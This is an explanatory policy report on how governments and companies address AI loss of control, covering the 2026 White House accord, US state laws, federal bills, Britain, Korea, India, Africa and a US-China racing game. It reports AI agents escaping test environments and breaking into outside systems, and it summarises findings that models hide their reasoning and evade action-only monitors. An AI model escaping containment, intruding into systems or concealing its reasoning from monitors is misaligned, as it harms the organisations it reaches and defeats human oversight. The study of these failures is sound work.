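Johnson soon got his meeting and contributed to its outcome. At a state dinner for Xi Jinping in late September, he sat next to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and their conversation gave Zuckerberg the idea for an industry pledge. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which summarises reporting by Semafor and Politico.

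Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. (xAI is part of SpaceX, and later White House statements use that name.) Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft came to the lunch, but neither company signed. In Europe, by contrast, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code of Practice and Meta refused.

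The accord, which has fewer than 400 words, calls for each company to have four layers of controls and audits. Webindia123 describes these layers in detail in *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). On 3 December, the White House and the companies agreed on dates for each layer, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

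| Layer | What the company promises | Date | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Timetable by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Which tests to use and how much risk to accept |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | 31 December 2026 | How independent the team is from the people building the models |
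| External auditor | Let an outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 | When the audit must finish and whether anyone may publish it |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and see that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether the government or the public learns anything |

None of the four layers mentions loss of control. They come closest with the word "alignment" and the promise about unintended access. That promise covers almost exactly what had gone wrong that summer. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from test environments, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord thus deals with how a loss of control might start, but not with what a company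 should do next, such as shutting the model down, tracing copies or pausing training.

The accord's controls apply during training as well as after release. In this respect the accord goes further than European or Chinese law, neither of which clearly covers unreleased models.

The board committee may be the layer with the most potential. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If that is right, staff had seen the danger and executives had not acted. More monitoring would not have helped much, but a committee of directors who heard the warnings directly might have.

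### Who would punish a breach?

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), an AFP news agency report, quotes the French lawyer Eric Barbry asking who will punish companies that ignore the accord. He added that an audit will not prevent incidents. He saw some value in voluntary codes, which companies can't easily dismiss while demands for regulation are growing.

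Administration officials respond that securities law will do much to hold AI companies accountable. Curi reports that Scott Kupor, a former Silicon Valley investor who helps lead the president's task force on AI, believes outside audits and reports to the board create legal risks for a company that rival those of ordinary government oversight. The reasoning seems to be that if an auditor tells a board committee that the company cannot reliably contain its models, and the company keeps assuring investors that it can, it may have misled them. The investors or the regulator could then sue, so directors would have a strong motive to get the fault fixed.

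This could work at Meta, Nvidia and Google, whose shares trade publicly. But securities law protects people who buy shares, and the victims of an escaped model would mostly be other people. A company can also protect itself by warning investors instead of fixing anything. Anthropic already warns them in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. Investors who read that before buying shares would find it hard to claim they were misled about the general danger, though they might still have a case over a false statement about a particular safeguard.

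David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, compared the meeting to Bretton Woods, the 1944 conference that designed the postwar monetary system. Amodei and Zuckerberg, who agree on little else about AI policy, both called the accord a start. Elon Musk, who signed it, said the executives had agreed to "grading each other's homework". His criticism is a little unfair, since the accord calls for outside auditors. But the same companies will meet to agree on the standards, and each will write its own internal standards.

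Academics quoted by Rugaber and colleagues were also split. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the public should trust companies so much to police themselves as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and a change in the competition that drives companies to take risks. The companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before, so the accord may change their behaviour less than the ceremony suggested.

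Because of the December dates, anyone will be able to check easily by New Year's Day whether each company has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder to learn what the auditor was allowed to see.

The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Kupor is wary because he thinks fixed legislation would rest on "a static set of knowledge" and soon go out of date. This is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but it is less persuasive against the accord's own contents. A legal duty to hire an outside auditor and report to the board would not become obsolete when a new model came out.

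The task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days from its creation in early October to make recommendations. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to Curi, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael fear that it would slow development or reduce competition.

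### An old consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against a company for breaking its public promises, because federal law forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A developer that advertises safeguards it doesn't have may be deceiving its customers. A developer whose product seriously harms customers in ways they could not reasonably avoid may be acting unfairly.

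In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents", October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and might force it to change how it designs its models (Axios, "The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe", October 2026).

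This is a stronger tool than the accord, since companies must answer a subpoena, but it is awkward to use for this purpose. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, so it negotiates an order that it can later enforce with fines. The law protects consumers, and a platform such as Hugging Face may not be a customer of the company whose agent breaks into it. It is also harder to accuse a developer of breaking its promises if it has made few. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps run both enforcement and the voluntary approach, since he is also a vice chair of the task force that works with the companies on the accord.

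### California's incident law

On 29 September 2025, a year before the accord, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. It was the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states. In 2024 he had vetoed a tougher bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, a requirement that SB 53 does not include.

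The law took effect in January 2026 and covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The legislature's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), list loss of control among the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, next to hacking and biological attacks. Findings, like European recitals, are not binding, but the law's binding definitions also cover loss of control. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One way this can happen is through a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

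A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces such risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. It must review the framework every year and publish any changes within 30 days. With each new model, it publishes a report summarising its risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them. Every three months it also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from internal use, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, which gives California information about unreleased models.

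Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The California State Assembly's analysis lists four kinds of incident. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and the second is harm from any catastrophic risk that materializes. The third is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

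California's definition counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The law firm ZwillGen makes the definition sound much broader by summarising it as covering behaviour that risks "loss of control over the system". The agents that broke into Hugging Face did digital damage, so the intrusion would not count unless it also hurt somebody. OpenAI might have had to report it under the last category, but only if the agents deceived the company rather than merely exploiting a weakness in its software.

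If Heron, the imaginary European model, copied itself to a rented server and nobody was harmed, its developer would have five days to file a report under the European Code, while a Californian developer might never have to file one. Legislators presumably wanted to spare companies from reporting every malfunction, but officials could end up not hearing about the near misses they would learn most from.

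The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, far less than the European Commission can. Fines for multiple violations can add up, but the richest developers will probably care more about the embarrassment of a lawsuit than about the fine.

In California, a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework breaks the law. If the framework says the developer will stop using a model that evades monitoring, the attorney general can enforce that commitment. But a company can protect itself by writing vaguely, and disclosure does little to stop one that openly accepts a high risk. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scores the law against ten principles, such as safety and accountability, and finds only partial or vague agreement with them. It also questions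 whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risk.

### New York's faster deadline

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger than the one that will take effect. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required them to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this showed that critical harm had become more likely, even if no one had been injured. The Hugging Face intrusion might well have met that standard.

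Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments. The amended act largely follows California's definitions and drops the ban on release, but it keeps a shorter deadline for reports and creates a new office to oversee developers.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
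| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | The same group |
| Must publish | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
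| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The new office may matter more than the shorter deadline. It belongs to a department that supervises banks and insurers and is used to questioning large companies. It will also publish annual reports, so the public should learn something about how developers behave.

### Can Washington override the states?

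The Trump administration wants a single national policy. Supporters argue that models are used across state borders and that companies cannot build a different one for each state. Critics say Washington would be replacing binding state rules with voluntary ones.

Congress has so far declined to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. The order can pressure states, but it cannot repeal their laws.

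In 2026 the White House published a proposal for legislation that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. It was still a proposal on 1 July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft bill, which appeared around the time of Trump's June order, would temporarily suspend certain state laws while creating a federal framework. The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, but that suit challenges a law on algorithmic discrimination. Frontier safety laws may be harder to challenge, since they mostly require companies to describe their practices, not to change their models' answers.

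SB 53 also allows California to let developers comply through a federal reporting system, if the federal government adopts one at least as strict as the state's. Supporters of a national standard could therefore get much of what they want by writing one strict enough to qualify.

### Reviews and bans in Congress

Two kinds of bill would go well beyond disclosure. The first, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require safety reviews. The Department of Energy would test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for risks that include loss of control, and a developer that released such a model without taking part in the testing would owe at least $1 million a day. After a month, it would owe at least $30 million, far more than any single fine in California or New York.

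This comes close to the approval system that Trump's June order disclaims. It would also have government testers examine models before the public is exposed to them, which no state law does. Its weakness, like the European Code's, is in the tests, and people might trust a model that passed more than they should.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI, which researchers define as AI that surpasses humans, and systems that show "precursor" traits listed in the bill. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law.

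The case for a ban is that reports, audits and fines would all come too late if nobody could stop a superintelligent system. A developer may not know that it has built such a system until afterwards, so a legislator who accepts this argument also has to forbid the steps leading up to one, which is why the precursor traits are included.

They are also where the bill is most vulnerable. "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (November 2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would cover systems people already use. This problem is hard to avoid. The ability to help build a more capable successor might be the best available warning sign, but a law that listed it would also cover the coding tools that AI companies use every day. If legislators raised the threshold enough to exclude every existing product, they would lose some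 of the early warning that the list was meant to give.

A supporter could answer that the ban is meant to cover some current systems, since these are the systems that escaped in 2026. That answer is consistent, but it turns a ban on a future technology into a ban on part of an existing one, which would harm the people and companies who depend on it.

In November, Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. This narrower measure would regulate something developers do and leave most uses of existing models alone. It addresses Anthropic's worry about faults passing from one model to the next. Legislators would still have to decide how much of the work a human researcher must do for it not to count as self-improvement, and AI companies already give their models a growing share of that work.

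## Governments outside the three largest AI powers

If the British or Kenyan parliament banned recursive self-improvement, the ban would stop very little of it, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Such a government can ask those companies for permission to test new models, set conditions for selling them domestically, or leave prevention to others and concentrate on using AI well. Britain has mainly asked to test models and South Korea has set conditions for selling them, while India and most of the African governments with a published AI strategy have prioritized using AI.

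### Britain tests models it cannot demand

Britain relies on its AI Security Institute. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in October that the institute has more than 100 technical specialists (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists what they test, including hacking, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people. The tests of autonomous behaviour bear most directly on loss of control. In the full trends report, two leading models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time on tests of skills needed for self-replication, although the institute thought a real attempt was unlikely to work.

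The institute has no legal right to see any model before release. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, the disclosure of incidents, or any action if the institute considers a model dangerous and its developer disagrees.

The arrangement broke down briefly in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*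 (2026). Access returned after 17 days. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) treats the reversal as a softening of the Trump administration's attitude to international safety work. Narayan credited weeks of talks, including a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at a Scottish country house.

So Britain needs the goodwill of the American government as well as the companies. A law compelling access might not have helped much in September, because a developer facing a British demand and a conflicting American request could have delayed its British release.

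### What the testers found in December

The institute has used its access to produce unusually useful evidence about control. On 2 December 2026 it published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. An AI agent is monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. Developers now commonly monitor agents with a second AI model, which reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting), or both, and can block an action before it does harm.

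In May the institute predicted that such oversight would weaken unless developers acted. Its researchers then tracked the properties that oversight depends on while testing new models before release. Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

The institute reported in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. They are also better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to, so innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence of innocent behaviour. In another test, researchers told models to escape from weak simulated test environments. When a monitor could see only the models' actions, recent models evaded it more often than earlier ones had. The institute does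 not think other methods can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

These results mostly show capability. The models hid their reasoning or escaped because they were told to, and the barriers were deliberately weak. The results don't show how often a model would try either on its own, though Taylor and colleagues point out that recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing, show that agents do not always behave as intended. The findings are a particular problem for British policy because testing is Britain's main response to loss of control, and a model that can manage what its examiners see is harder to test.

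### The law that Britain keeps postponing

In July 2024 the UK's new Labour government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for Parliament, that it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, MPs on the business committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. They identified ten gaps, including mandatory incident reporting, controls on models that companies use internally, and a power to stop a release.

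British ministers gave differing signals on AI regulation in autumn 2026. In October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. By December, the government wanted an international agreement first and planned to use its 2027 G20 presidency to get one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

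Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, justified waiting to legislate by telling the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He said dealing with the risks of AI was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching them go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

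Reynolds is right that Parliament can't stop a laboratory in California from training a model. His worry about access is harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted much more demanding rules in Europe, but leaving the EU would mean losing a far larger market. The risk also depends on the measure. A developer might well avoid Britain because of a licensing system, but it would have little reason to leave over a duty to report incidents, since California already imposes one.

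In his October speech, Narayan used history to argue for putting expertise before law. Early laws to protect children in British mills achieved little because nobody could enforce them, so in 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. This is a good argument for having an institute, but the 1833 inspectors had a legal right to enter mills, and the AI Security Institute has no equivalent right.

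Britain's nearest thing to a binding rule on loss of control is in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water and was before the House of Lords in October. Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how to strengthen the bill against "AI cyber and loss of control risks", for example by getting near misses identified and reported. He also announced work on a plan for how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Regulating essential services suits a country that depends on foreign AI fairly well, because Parliament can regulate a British water company that gives an agent access to its systems, even if it may be unable to regulate the agent's developer.

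### A Korean law and an Indian guideline

South Korea already has the kind of general law that Britain lacks. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The government passed it to develop AI and to establish trust in it, and the law's full title refers to both aims. South Korea has its own AI developers and wants to rank third in the world, behind the United States and China. Officials think people will adopt AI faster if they trust it.

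The Act applies its main safety duties to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in California. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The article containing these duties does not mention loss of control. As in Europe, the statute imposes a general duty, and a less formal text names this particular danger. In South Korea, that text is the mandate of the AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 inside a state research institute. The ministry gave it the job of dealing with risks from AI's technical limits, human misuse and potential loss of control.

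Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in South Korea, so officials there have someone to question about models built abroad. Officials have little leverage, however, because the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000) and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The duties may also apply to hardly anyone, because the compute threshold is only one of several conditions, and the ministry said when the law took effect that no model anywhere met them all.

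Even with these limits, the Act suggests that Reynolds exaggerated the choice facing a mid-sized country, because no developer would give up the Korean market to avoid a fine of $20,000. If the ministry later wants to cover more models or raise fines, it can amend a law that companies already follow. Reynolds worries that companies might leave after such a change, which the Korean law has not yet tested.

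India has chosen not to pass a general AI law for now. Its information technology ministry published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025, and one of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". The guidelines list loss of control as a category of risk, along with malicious use, bias, transparency failures, systemic risks and threats to national security. They address loss of control mainly through human oversight, backed by voluntary commitments from industry. They also propose a national database of AI incidents and give India's AI Safety Institute, a network of universities and research bodies, a role in testing.

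India's approach to AI regulation reflects its development goals. Indian officials see AI as a way to bring services to people who have never had them, in languages that foreign companies have neglected, and the state subsidises computing power so that Indian researchers and start-ups can afford to train models. A rule that slowed this work would delay those services, and it would not stop a model from escaping human control in another country.

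India does regulate AI harms that voters have already seen, such as deepfakes. In February 2026 the ministry amended its binding rules for online platforms to require labels on AI-generated content and much faster removal of unlawful material. Its approach to loss of control, which voters have not seen, is voluntary, but this doesn't come from a general dislike of regulation.

### Russia's fear of foreign models

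Russian leaders have talked more about depending on other countries' AI than about AI escaping human control. In November 2023 President Vladimir Putin told a conference in Moscow that foreign dominance of AI in Russia would be unacceptable and dangerous. He complained that Western models ignore Russian culture and argued that banning AI was impossible. At the UN Security Council meeting in July 2023, where China's ambassador called for warning mechanisms, Russia's representative questioned whether the council should discuss AI at all and said experts might need years to study it first. These statements are not enough to firmly establish the Russian government's position on uncontrollable AI.

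### What African governments say they want

The fullest evidence on African priorities comes from *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026). The paper collects 35 speeches, press releases and statements on AI from ten governments and the African Union, made between 2023 and 2026. It also includes national AI strategies or similar frameworks from 13 countries, plus the African Union's own.

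They read each document in full rather than sorting the texts by computer, because the collection was too small and varied. They rated each strategy on its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety and risk, and how specific it was about institutions and enforcement. They also divided risks into "proximate" and "structural". Proximate risks come from systems already in use and include disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. Structural risks are longer-term and harder for one country to manage, and include AI-enabled concentration of power, weaker human oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare.

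All 14 strategies scored "high" on development. The scores for safety varied much more.

| Attention to safety in the strategy | Governments |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

The speeches show a similar range. Iluobe and Selvan call Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda "development champions", whose leaders present AI mainly as a source of growth. They call Morocco, Kenya, South Africa and the African Union "governance advocates", and place Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda between the two groups. It helps to study both strategies and speeches because they can differ. Ethiopia's strategy scores fairly well on safety, but its speeches score low, and its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said that "our slumber worries me more than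 AI".

When governments do discuss safety, they overwhelmingly mean proximate risks. Nigeria's strategy includes a formal framework for assessing risk. Structural risks get little attention in the strategies or speeches.

These results depend partly on how Iluobe and Selvan sorted the risks, and they don't report checking whether a second reader would give the same ratings. Kenya's strategy, for example, discusses the power of technology platforms and "data colonialism", which another reader might well have counted as structural risks. The structural category also combines loss of control with dependence on foreign technology and the erosion of democracy, so the study can't show how often officials mention AI escaping control in particular. But they probably hardly ever do, since even this broad category is nearly empty.

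The sample also leaves out most of the continent, because the great majority of African states have no AI strategy. Those that have one may lack the staff to carry it out, and a strategy does not bind companies.

### Is this a rich country's worry?

A government that can't provide reliable electricity may reasonably find it strange to be asked about superintelligence. Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian investor Tony Elumelu, who argues that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while people there lack electricity. On this view, AI safety is a luxury for countries that have already met more basic needs. Loss of control over AI has killed nobody, while health ministries already face diseases that kill people every year.

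The objection also concerns who sets the agenda. If summits, institutes and foreign grants concentrate on runaway AI, officials in poorer countries may do the same and put off dealing with biased lending software or election deepfakes. The fear can also lead to rules that hurt these countries. Limits on open-weight models would take away the cheapest way for a start-up in Lagos or Lucknow to build its own AI products, even though the start-up did nothing to create the danger the limits are meant to prevent.

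Iluobe and Selvan reply that the most important AI risks for African countries are already present, including disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs. These harms are a good reason to spend more on AI safety in general, but a much weaker reason to spend more on preventing loss of control. Someone who thinks the fear of losing control is a distraction could cite the same harms.

Their argument about dependence is stronger. Once a country has chosen its suppliers, data centres and technical standards, they are slow and expensive to change, so a government that waits may find that others have made the important decisions. Others are making those decisions now. Iluobe and Selvan report that Africa produces less than 0.5 per cent of the world's machine learning and large language models, and that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. They also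 cite research finding that safety tests designed elsewhere don't work reliably in African settings, where languages and infrastructure differ.

A country that runs its tax office and hospital bookings on one American model would suffer the damage if that model went badly wrong, despite having had no say in the developer's precautions. It could also be harmed by the remedy, such as a shutdown. The US Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 for American reasons, and a foreign hospital that relied on one of them would have had no say in the decision.

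Having a say in prevention takes staff, however. A small ministry that sends its two AI specialists to a summit has nobody left to examine the lending software, and one small country's presence may change nothing. Countries that negotiate together, for instance through the African Union, would achieve more for the same effort.

### Does one fear push out another?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, described present harms such as discrimination, or described benefits. Participants were more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. Those who read the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe but no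 less worried about present harms.

This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI risks. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a person can easily worry about two things at once, but a ministry with one legal team has to choose which bill to draft first. The participants also came from two rich countries, and the objection is mainly about other countries.

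Institutions sometimes narrow their attention. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The EU's Digital Omnibus delayed rules on hiring software but left the duties on loss of control in place. Neither example is clear-cut, because the British change put crime and national security first and the European delay also had practical causes. Still, people who work on discrimination lost something both times, and their concern is reasonable.

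The African study suggests that the hope of growth, rather than fear of runaway AI, has left less room in national strategies for both present harms and long-term risks. Six of the 13 strategies pay little attention to safety of any kind, and long-term risks hardly appear in any of them. If fear were crowding out present harms, the strategies that neglect those harms should discuss long-term risks at length.

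Uuk and colleagues point out that some tests are useful for both worries, so a government with little money doesn't always have to choose between them. For example, a test of how well a model persuades people is relevant both to election fraud and to a system that persuades its operators to let it bypass their controls.

Some precautions are useful whichever fear turns out to be justified. A hospital that limits what its AI agent can change, and keeps enough staff who can book patients without it, is better prepared if somebody abroad has to switch the model off, if the software has an ordinary failure, or if the supplier doubles its prices.

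## What rival governments have agreed and what competition prevents

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's frontier models, so an agreement between their governments could slow AI development more than an agreement between any other two. Officials in both countries say that humans must stay in control of AI, and they have met several times since 2024 to discuss its risks. By early December 2026 they had agreed on a dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and a sentence about nuclear weapons, but not that either country would hold back any model.

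### A game with two racers

A hypothetical game shows how two governments can share a fear of losing control of AI and still race to build it. Each state decides whether its developers will race or hold back. If both hold back, each gains 3, in arbitrary units of wealth and security. If both race, each gains 2, because they spend more and neither gets ahead. A state that races alone gains 4, and its rival gains nothing.

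Each state that races also adds an expected loss of *x* (the size of the loss times its probability) to both states, because damage from an escaped model would cross borders.

| Outcome for one state | Payoff | If *x* = 0.5 | If *x* = 1.5 | If *x* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 − *x* | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Both race | 2 − 2*x* | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| It restrains alone | −*x* | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |

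When *x* is 0.5, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing brings 3.5 instead of 3 if the rival restrains itself, and 1 instead of −0.5 if the rival races. Game theorists say that racing "dominates", and here it does so whenever *x* is below 1. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had restrained themselves.

This can happen even if both governments are sensible and sincere. At *x* = 0.9, both could judge the danger correctly, know that the other agrees, and still race, leaving each with a payoff of 0.2. Each state's racing harms both, but each counts only the half of the damage that falls on itself.

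When *x* is between 1 and 2, it is stable for both states to race or for both to hold back, meaning that neither can do better by changing its choice alone. At 1.5, a state that expects its rival to hold back gets 3 by doing the same and 2.5 by racing. If it expects its rival to race, it gets −1 by racing too and −1.5 by holding back. Both states would prefer joint restraint, but neither wants to hold back alone. When *x* is above 2, a state does better by holding back whatever its rival does.

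### Trust and inspection

Nobody knows the true value of *x*, so each government acts on its own estimate. Suppose one puts it at 0.5 and the other at 1.5. The first will race regardless, and the second, knowing this, will race too. Persuading only one government of the danger changes nothing unless its estimate rises above 2, in which case it will restrain itself even if the other races. President Trump has called fears of imminent extinction a hoax, while President Xi wants measures to prevent loss of control. If those remarks reflect their real estimates, the race continues because of Trump's.

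When *x* is between 1 and 2, the result depends on trust. A state does better by holding back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below *x* − 1. That threshold falls from 50 per cent when *x* is 1.5 to 10 per cent when *x* is 1.1, where a little suspicion is enough to ruin a deal that both sides want.

Inspection could save a deal even when *x* is below 1. Suppose both states promise restraint, and each will start racing as soon as it catches the other cheating, early enough to draw level. A cheat who gets caught then receives 2 − 2*x* instead of 4 − *x*. Cheating does not pay if the chance of getting caught is above

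(1 − *x*) ÷ (2 + *x*)

At *x* = 0.5, that is only 20 per cent. Even if racing were perfectly safe, a 50 per cent chance would be enough. But this depends heavily on catching the cheat early, because a state gains nothing from learning of a secret project after its rival has won.

Inspecting AI development is difficult. Outsiders can spot a large data centre in satellite images and estimate how much electricity it uses, but they can't tell from this whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors inside the building could learn more, but they would also see things that the owner wants to keep from competitors and the host government wants to keep from spies.

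### What the game leaves out

American companies compete with China, but *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) suggests that the fiercest pressure on them has come from one another. A government that chose restraint would have to impose it on companies that each had their own reasons to continue. Even if Washington and Beijing both stopped, a developer in another country could carry on, perhaps starting from an existing American or Chinese open-weight model.

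The game also gives both states the same prospects. Suppose instead that one is well ahead and expects to gain 3.5 even if both race. If it puts *x* at 0.2, it expects 3.1 from the race and 3 from joint restraint, so it has no reason to want a deal. The state that is behind may not want one either, because its leaders could see joint restraint as a promise to stay behind.

Restraint can mean anything from halting all training to delaying one release by a month. Governments can also cooperate without any restraint, for example by warning each other about accidents while they continue to compete. Most of what Washington and Beijing have agreed so far is this second kind of cooperation.

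### Geneva and a sentence about nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. In their separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. China also wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance.

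Six months later, on the sidelines of a summit in Peru, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. The agreement was real but easy to reach, because handing launch decisions to software would gain a state little and could destroy it. In the game's terms, *x* is far above 2, so each side would refuse to hand over those decisions even if the other did. Neither therefore needed to inspect the other's command systems before agreeing. For the same reason, the agreement probably changed neither side's plans, and it gives little guidance on frontier models, where the gains from going first are much larger.

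The official talks then stopped for two years, by Thorbecke's count.

### The Washington summit

Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials quoted there argued that talking was in the United States' own interest because Washington would learn about China's advances and weaknesses.

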